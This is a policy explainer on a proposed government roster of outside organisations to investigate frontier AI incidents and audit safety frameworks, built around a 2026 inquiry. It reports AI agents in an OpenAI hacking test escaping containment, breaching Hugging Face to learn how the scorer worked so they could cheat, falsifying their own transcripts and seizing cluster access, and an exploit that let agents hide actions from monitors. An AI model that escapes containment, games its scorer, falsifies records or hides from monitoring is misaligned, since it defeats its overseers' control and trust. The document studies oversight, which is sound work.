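# A Government Roster of Outside Organisations to Investigate AI Incidents and Check Safety Frameworks

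## What a government roster of outside investigators is

A government roster of outside investigators is a standing list of organisations that a government approves in advance and can then send into frontier AI developers. These developers are the small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An organisation on the list could investigate a serious incident or check whether a developer follows its own published safety rules. With the list already in place, officials would not have to find a competent team, vet it and negotiate its access in the week after an incident.

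Under a roster, the government decides which organisations qualify, and a formal act, the call-out, assigns one of them to a particular case. As far as the public record shows, no government runs a full roster of this kind for AI. In the nearest US arrangement, the companies choose the auditor. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

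### Investigating an incident and checking compliance

An incident investigator starts from a harmful or unauthorised event and tries to work out what happened, why, and what should change, and can do this without asking whether anyone broke a rule. Anthropic's trouble with its hacking tests in the summer of 2026 is a small example. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the company found transcripts suggesting that models under test might have had internet access, and that it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, opened its own investigation. An investigator would consider that the tests ran without the standard filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts around its generally available models. Anthropic planned to control outside test environments more tightly and to monitor transcripts and network activity more broadly.

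A compliance assessment checks a developer's conduct against its written commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Elon Musk's company xAI had committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The assessor reports whether xAI kept its commitment; xAI's reasons are a separate matter. The finding also depends on the wording of the framework. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. An assessor holding xAI to the final text would have no breach to report on that point, however worrying the results.

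The industry usually uses "third-party assessment" to mean something other than the work of a government roster. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines it as evaluating frontier models to confirm or add to the evidence for claims about their capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, divides such work into confirming a developer's own tests, testing by independent methods, and providing expertise the developer lacks. The Forum does not include regulatory compliance assessments.

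Outsiders learn little from testing a model about who decided what inside the company, or which monitors were running during an incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, for example, that tests on a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo has been preparing to do this work itself, so the argument partly promotes its own services.

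### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for, what safeguards it applies and when it holds off on developing or releasing a model. Twelve companies published one following the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, under various names such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process. The developer's staff first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it does, they apply safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, think a complete framework should also state the maximum risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity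 of harm. It should set the protection required at each measured level of danger, and commit the company to pausing if the protection falls short. It should also say who makes these decisions and who checks them.

The developer writes the framework, runs the tests and can revise the text. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored, so the percentages matter less than the frameworks' wording. Most of the companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to decisions as large as pausing development, which makes those commitments very hard to break. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal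 audit, which in other industries provides at least one check on what a company says about itself.

Even if a company is honest and its framework is precise, outsiders cannot tell whether it follows the framework without an independent audit. Stelling and colleagues base their scores on documents, and they acknowledge that a developer with careful practices but little documentation may score below one with good documentation and poor follow-through. Developers cannot solve this problem by publishing everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions instead.

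A developer also has an interest in not reporting breaches of its own rules, because a report may delay a product and, in California, lead to a fine. State law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court has yet to test that allegation, but a company's own assurances carry little weight in such a dispute.

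Developers have begun to bring in outside evaluators, but they do not always ask them to check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic said in September 2026, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, that embedded evaluators can verify whether it is keeping its commitments. OpenAI named four assessors in November, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and found that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

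### Organisations that could be listed

The obvious candidates for the roster are specialist evaluators, several of which are non-profits. METR, a Californian non-profit, has the broadest record. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with access to each company's most capable internal models. A METR team has had employee-like access at Anthropic since October 2026. Redwood Research, another non-profit, supplied one of the three people who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three spent six days on site in all.

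Others have narrower specialities. Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce examines the tests used on models, and also lists incident investigations as a line of research. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviours such as deception. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research and Transluce, along with METR and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Goodfire is a borderline case because the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own research staff, which makes its role closer to a contractor's than an investigator's. A government compiling a roster would have to decide whether that kind of expertise is enough to qualify.

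Commercial assessors offer scale. Anthropic and the consulting group Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Cybersecurity assessment firms such as Irregular could investigate incidents where the main question is how an agent got through a computer system's defences. However, commercial assessors may have a conflict of interest if they do other business with AI developers. On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have the final say over the contents and conclusions of their published reports.

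The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. The letter does not rule this out if the fee is the same whatever Accenture finds, but a large consulting relationship between the two companies would be harder to reconcile with the letter's conditions. METR, a non-profit, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

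Universities and federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) are the remaining candidates. Professors at Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, which shows interest and expertise. A department would still need to assemble a team that could leave at short notice. An FFRDC is a research body that a university, non-profit or company runs long-term for a sponsoring federal agency. It can work closely with government, including on national security, without being part of the civil service.

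Such a roster would have few qualified candidates. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, who wants third parties to have a much larger role, considers METR the closest to a complete investigator and embedded evaluator. He thinks Apollo is getting there and the rest are far from able to do the whole job. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group that would put government examiners first, says there is no healthy market in private verification. These three want quite different things, so their agreement is fairly good evidence of a shortage.

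### The two closest proposals

In September 2026, Leicht proposed that the US government give qualified third parties official standing to investigate incidents and provide continuing oversight. After an incident, the government would send one of them into the developer to report on what happened and what should change. Between incidents, a few of their staff would stay on the developer's premises, read logs and internal messages, and ask to speak to executives. Leicht wants them to watch the company and not just its models, because he thinks many of the worst risks come from training decisions that a company makes long before it releases anything.

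Leicht argues for sending outside evaluators rather than officials because the US government currently lacks the expertise, while the evaluators have it and can hire quickly. Several departments are also competing to run AI policy, and expertise built inside one of them could be wasted if another ends up in charge. The evaluators already know the developers' staff and culture. He also regards stationing officials inside private companies as a more intrusive use of state power than sending outsiders who have no authority of their own.

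That familiarity is also the weak point, because evaluators who get on well with developers may go easy on them. Leicht expects evaluators to become more adversarial once the government, rather than the developer, requires their presence. No track record yet supports this prediction about incentives, and he calls long-run oversight of the evaluators an open problem.

At first, he asks only that a White House official phone a company and tell it to let the evaluators in. Formal agreements, contracts, FFRDC status or a statute could come later. He sets out no criteria for admitting organisations and no procedure for removing them, so the result would be official recognition for a few known organisations, which is less than a roster.

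*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's blueprint of August 2026, starts with a statute. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic involved) and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for these developers' safety frameworks. Examiners would then check whether each developer follows its framework, which ARI calls compliance assurance, and whether the framework meets the federal minimum, which it calls adequacy assurance. Private bodies could eventually help with compliance assurance, but ARI would never delegate adequacy assurance. The xAI case shows why adequacy needs checking, since a developer can comply fully with a framework that has lost its thresholds.

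The private bodies would need accreditation, a formal finding by a recognised authority that an organisation is competent to do a defined kind of assessment. In ARI's design, only the government can grant accreditation, which it does separately for each area of risk and can revoke. ARI calls these bodies independent verification organisations, a term for private organisations that a state recognises to verify AI developers against set standards, as in California's SB 813. The part of the blueprint that most resembles a roster with a call-out is its provision for for-cause examinations, unscheduled checks that an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure can trigger. The government could direct an accredited organisation to carry one out.

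It would not exist at first. ARI plans three phases:

- Government examiners do all the work.
- Each developer also chooses one accredited verifier for each area of risk, alongside the government's examiners.
- The developer chooses one verifier for each area and the government assigns a second.

Work would shift to private verifiers only in areas where the regulator certifies that enough capacity exists, and the government would always keep a share of the examinations. The list of verifiers would be empty when such a law took effect, and ARI has designed the scheme to work even if the list stays empty.

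Each proposal gives details that the other lacks. Leicht describes an investigator who can go in soon after an incident, but offers few rules about who qualifies or what the developer must hand over. ARI sets out detailed rules for compliance checks, but does not say whether a for-cause examination would trace the causes of an incident or only look for breaches. On staffing, Leicht would use the few teams that exist now and help them grow, while ARI would give the government the money and hiring powers to build its own.

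### Two alternatives

Under a roster, outside organisations would investigate, as they do in ad-hoc engagements, but the government would decide when an inquiry begins, as it does with a public investigative agency. In a public agency, the government employs the investigators and gives them legal powers, as the United States does with the National Transportation Safety Board for air crashes. In an ad-hoc engagement, an outside organisation reviews one case on terms it negotiates with the developer at the time. Those terms can be restrictive even for routine work. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it.

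## How outside investigations worked without a roster in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI hacking test escaped their isolated environments, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The engagement was ad hoc and voluntary, and it is unusually well documented because the investigators published a long account of what they could and could not do.

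### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, sixteen days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, and started on OpenAI's premises that evening. They planned to stay two days but spent six there, spread over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes the extra time mainly to the first batches of data, which were too incomplete to support firm conclusions.

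The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent. OpenAI supplied roughly 200 more during the first visit, and late on the last day it provided the full contents of the message board the agents had used to communicate. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data, saying it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct the rest.

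On the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and could trace only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the team back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had selected these transcripts with a simple search and disclosed how it worked. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed they had found the agent behind another six.

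If the investigators had stopped after two days, as planned, they would have based their conclusions on less than a third of the activity and had no way of knowing it. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, and collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out:

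- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were

OpenAI also set the formal window for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, though virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July onwards. The investigators could not look into agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigation therefore covered a week of events and only some of the causes, and it could not address what should change.

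The investigators also had no access to the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it by the time the team arrived. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The team could read what the model had done, but could not change its instructions and run it again to see whether it would act the same way. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for other data. They spoke in some depth to nine of its researchers.

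Three people also could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had also powered the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack.

The results were often poor. One of these analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may make the agents look better than they were. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe it had (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

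METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI also let the team process text ten times as fast on the last visit as on the first.

### What the investigators found

Despite these limits, the team established that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Outsiders had not known this, and OpenAI's earlier statements had not made it clear.

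The investigators also corrected the accepted explanation of the motive. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat without being disqualified. Platformer's columnist admits in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that he had believed the agents were after the answers to their test. The agents had already worked out how to produce those answers, so locking them up would not have removed the motive.

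The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so. OpenAI's own question was about the test. An estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible by the permitted method, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

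OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. It also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

The public has mostly OpenAI's word on whether the company could have prevented the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's report to 37, but only OpenAI's covered the events before and after the attack. OpenAI's report was also the source for Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reported that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The METR and Redwood team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside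 their remit.

There is a similar gap after 13 July. OpenAI disclosed that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Platformer points out that OpenAI said very little about what followed and that the outside team could not ask about it.

### Was it independent?

Some readers refused to call the report independent because OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and kept the right to remove non-public information. OpenAI could also decline to invite the same people next time.

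The investigators partly conceded the last point. They wrote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

Mother Jones applied a stricter standard in November, in a critical article about OpenAI's later arrangements: in a truly independent investigation, the company would not have the final say over much of what outsiders investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI contests.)

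The criticism seems right about the questions but weaker about the answers. The team had no fee to lose, published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and described its own limits at length. It also reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions beyond what the text indicated. But readers cannot tell which judgment calls favoured OpenAI or how much they mattered. They have to trust three people who said they were under pressure to be accommodating. A better-designed arrangement would depend less on the investigators' character.

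### Other voluntary arrangements

Developers gave outsiders access several other times in 2026, mostly for planned reviews. The first was at Anthropic in March. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The scope was small, but the reviewer had three weeks for part of one system, whereas the Hugging Face team had six days to investigate an attack involving hundreds of agents.

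METR and Redwood ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

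Because of this pilot, METR and Redwood already had people inside OpenAI when the Hugging Face investigation began on 29 July. This probably made it easier to agree terms and start on the same day. If so, the investigation had some of the benefits of a standing arrangement by accident.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, announced in September, is much larger. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes access comparable to an employee's, with evaluators able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic itself chose Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. Separately, METR has been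 investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November were supposed to deliver on a promise. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. The four agreements differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
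- METR is running two assessments, of alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) and of monitoring. They focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results.
- Transluce's six-week review covers the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire is monitoring training runs, to help find and correct unwanted behaviour.

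This is a real expansion from March, when the most advanced outside investigation was one person looking at part of a monitoring system. But METR's scope is still narrower than what METR proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi approved of the choice of assessors and was glad OpenAI was doing this at all, but did not think it met Altman's pledge.

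All four agreements concern planned research. The announced tasks do not include investigating the next incident, so OpenAI and the assessors might have to negotiate again when one occurs.

### What a standing arrangement would change

Charnock and colleagues argue that agreeing access in advance would speed up the work after an incident, partly because evaluators would already know the developer's systems. The Hugging Face timeline supports this. Investigators arrived sixteen days after the attack ended, and it took another seventeen days for them to get nearly complete data. OpenAI had copied the message board by 20 July, but assembling the transcripts took until mid-August. The largest saving may therefore come from assembling data faster rather than from bringing investigators in sooner.

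Signing an access agreement early would therefore have helped, but agreeing early on which records to keep, and in what form, might have helped more. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct this in the time available. The investigators spent part of their second visit working out approximate times. They also spent some of their limited time building software for reading the transcripts. A listed organisation could build and test such software in advance.

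The table shows the main limits investigators faced in 2026 and how far an agreement made before an incident would help with each.

| Limit in 2026 | What advance agreement would change | What it would not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay:** 16 days to get in, then 17 more to get nearly complete data | Contracts, vetting and equipment would be ready, and the developer would know which records to keep | A developer could still notice or report an incident late |
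| **Scope:** seven questions and, in practice, one week of events | Causes, safeguards and fixes could be standard questions | A developer could insist on narrow terms, or refuse to sign |
| **Access:** no use of the main model, and data only on request | The developer could keep a secured copy for experiments and give reasons for any refusal | Someone would still have to settle disputes over security and trade secrets |
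| **Team size:** three people, with AI agents doing most of the reading | Listed organisations could keep staff on call, with tested tools and their own computing budget | Few people are qualified, and large incidents would still require AI analysis |
| **Future invitations:** OpenAI decided whether to ask the team back | If the agreement gave the government the call-out, a critical report would not cost the investigators the next case | Evaluators who want other work with a developer would still have a reason to keep it happy |

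Scope is the hardest of these to judge. OpenAI negotiated the November agreements as planned assessments, with months to prepare, and still settled on narrow terms. This is evidence that developers won't accept broader questions just because they are negotiated in advance. Given time, a company's lawyers may prepare for the worst case. There is a decent argument on the other side, which is that before an incident a developer does not know which answers will embarrass it. A government drawing up a roster should probably write the standard questions itself rather than rely on preparation alone to produce good ones.

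More staff would help with checking, but the Hugging Face team concluded that an investigation in the time they had would have been completely infeasible without AI assistance. Having models from several developers ready to analyse the evidence would help, because investigators would not have to depend on a model that took part in the incident.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

Voluntary access was fast, but the speed depended on OpenAI wanting the investigation. OpenAI let the investigators in on the day they reached agreement and invited them back twice within three weeks. A government department might have taken longer to arrange access. Altman's September pledge, however, took 65 days to become signed agreements, and critics thought the result fell short of it. Four long assessments are harder to arrange than a two-day visit, but a government could not count on the faster timetable.

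The argument from candour is stronger. Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming and collaborative during an unusually busy period. OpenAI confirmed the team's finding that most of the data was missing, then supplied the data. An investigator with legal powers can demand documents but would find it much harder to compel an engineer to suggest where to look. Staff who fear that their answers will end up in a lawsuit may volunteer little.

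Some of that candour could survive under a roster. The government would decide that an investigation takes place, but the developer's staff could still choose to be helpful once it started. It is uncertain whether they would, since the 2026 investigations all relied on consent and there is no compulsory one to compare them with. The Hugging Face case does show that openness on the agreed questions can go together with a firm refusal to discuss others.

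There is also a case for letting methods develop before writing rules. The investigators improvised a good deal. They devised their test for missing data on the second visit, and they did not run the search that revealed how many transcripts agents had falsified until the third. An earlier search had missed this. A rule written in June 2026 might well have required human investigators to read all the evidence, which would have made the job impossible.

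This is a good reason to keep methods of analysis out of the rules, but it does not apply to access. Deciding that a developer should preserve its records after an incident, or tell investigators why it has refused a request, does not require another year of experiments. Case-by-case negotiation over access has also given OpenAI's four assessors different terms, so it will be hard to compare their findings or to tell whether a gap in a report is due to limited evidence or to the terms of the contract.

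Voluntary arrangements also cover only the developers that agree to them. Anthropic and OpenAI have hosted embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for the idea, but that support commits their companies to very little.

### Missing preparation and missing power

Some of these limits would have remained even if OpenAI had agreed to every request. The transcripts would still have been incomplete, at least at first, because OpenAI had not stored the data in a form it could hand over quickly. There would still have been missing times, too few people and a need to build tools on the spot. These problems come from a lack of preparation. Money, trained staff and agreed record-keeping would do much to solve them, even if no government gained new powers.

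Other limits came from OpenAI's control. No technical obstacle prevented the investigators from asking about safeguards or the earlier warning signs. OpenAI had information on both and published some of it on the same day as the outside report. OpenAI also controlled future invitations. Better preparation would not change this control. Only a binding obligation, or political pressure too strong for a company to ignore, would remove it.

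OpenAI had cut off access to the main model after an incident of which that model was the main cause, which was a defensible precaution. If the company and the investigators had prepared, they might have had a secure facility where they could run the model safely. But OpenAI might still have refused to give access, perhaps to protect trade secrets, and the investigators would then have needed someone with the authority to overrule the company.

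A contract could supply some of that authority. Before any incident, a developer could sign one giving listed organisations a right to enter when the government calls on them, and a court could enforce it. The contract would bind only developers that signed it, and only while it lasted.

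## Legal authority to name outside organisations and send them in

A law, unlike a contract, can bind developers that have not agreed to it. For a roster to work, the law must grant four separate powers: to approve organisations, order a review, compel access to records and staff, and act on the findings. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI itself held something close to all four.

A government can hold one of these powers without the others. For example, it may be able to approve auditors but not send them into a company. The table compares the main American and European instruments.

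| Instrument | Approve organisations | Order a review | Compel access | Act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** (voluntary pledge, September 2026) | No, each company hires its own auditor | No, the companies have promised one | No | No, reports go to a committee of the company's board |
| **Executive Order 14409** (voluntary federal scheme, June 2026) | Only as "trusted partners" | No | No | No new power over developers |
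| **FRONTIER Act** (federal bill, not passed) | Yes, by licence | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes, through fines and court orders | Partly, with suspension of a model only in an emergency |
| **California's SB 813 and AB 1405** | Yes, the purpose of both | No | No | Mainly against auditors |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | No roster | The statute itself requires a yearly audit | For the yearly audit | By enforcing the statute |
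| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | No | No | No right for outside organisations | By enforcing developers' own duties |
| **EU AI Act, Article 92** | Yes, as independent experts | Yes, an evaluation of a model | Yes, to the model, with fines for refusal | Yes, up to withdrawing a model from the market |
| **Government contracts and agreements** | Yes | Only against the contractor | Only if the developer has agreed | Only as the contract provides |

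### The Accord and the June executive order

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor assesses whether it works, and an independent committee of the board oversees the team and the auditor.

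The auditor's job is therefore to test the company's controls. This job is narrower than checking whether the company follows its whole safety framework, and it does not include investigating an incident.

Under the timetable that officials and companies agreed on 3 December, the auditor may also start work before it knows what standard to apply. According to CNA, the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place. The companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, so an auditor hired on 31 December would have about a month to prepare anything for that meeting.

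President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could still argue that a company misled its customers if it advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one. Nobody has tried this with the Accord. Even if the FTC won, it would be punishing a broken promise some time after the event, and the case would not get an investigator into the building.

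The Accord also commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards together. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Competitors who agreed on a list of acceptable auditors might face a similar complaint, particularly from an auditor they left out. That risk is a practical reason for the government to draw up the list.

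In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). It set up a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before their public release. The order also includes a role for "trusted partners". Since the scheme is voluntary, that status could at most help an organisation get access that a developer is willing to give.

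The administration has not published the scheme's rules, so it is hard to say more about how the scheme treats outside assessors. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules. A later executive order could create a public roster that federal agencies would have to use. But an order can impose a new duty on a private company only if it rests on a power in the Constitution or a statute, and no federal statute requires a frontier developer to admit outside safety investigators.

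### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would fill much of that gap. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill contains two kinds of outside check, only one of which involves a roster.

The annual compliance audit would apply to "large" frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the past three years, have earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party each year to audit whether they had done so. The auditor would need demonstrated competence, including experience working with frontier safety specialists, but would not need a government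 licence.

"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation. The verifier would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and would report at least every six months. It would also assess risks from models that the company uses only internally. ARI's blueprint would never let private bodies judge adequacy, whereas the FRONTIER Act makes this their main task.

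A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. The licensed organisations would form a roster, but they would mostly work for the developers that hire them.

#### The power to send a verifier in

A short clause on "ad hoc assessments" comes closest to a power to send in an outside organisation. At any time, the Under Secretary could require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or require a licensed verifier to prepare one. The Under Secretary could do this to validate earlier findings, check whether a developer had made recommended corrections, or monitor significant changes in risk, "including after a critical safety incident".

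The clause refers to "a licensed IVO" (the bill's abbreviation for a verifier) without specifying whether this must be the one the developer already employs. The wording seems broad enough for the government to send a different organisation, which would matter if the regular verifier had missed the problem. But the bill has no procedure for choosing one and does not specify who would pay, though regulations could settle both points.

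The power in the bill also does not match the job of an incident investigator. The bill defines an assessment as a review of the adequacy of a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation. An investigator also has to establish what happened, in what order, and why. A verifier could reasonably do some of this, since it is hard to judge whether monitoring was adequate without knowing what it missed. But a developer's lawyers could object that a full reconstruction of the incident goes beyond an assessment.

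In the voluntary inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agreement with the outside team excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and the quality of its own investigation. The bill's definition of an assessment would clearly have covered the first two. It would have less clearly covered the questions OpenAI did allow, such as how the agents reasoned and collaborated.

The breach would probably have triggered the clause. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves), and deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls. The bill excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke deception from the deception category, but makes no such exception for loss of control, which it does not define. A developer would have to report an incident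 within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

Other bills differ on which incidents count. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it occurs outside structured testing. If the government used the same definition to decide when to send in an organisation from the roster, the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified because it began inside a test.

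#### Access and enforcement

A very large developer would have to give a verifier timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, as far as the assessment reasonably requires. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

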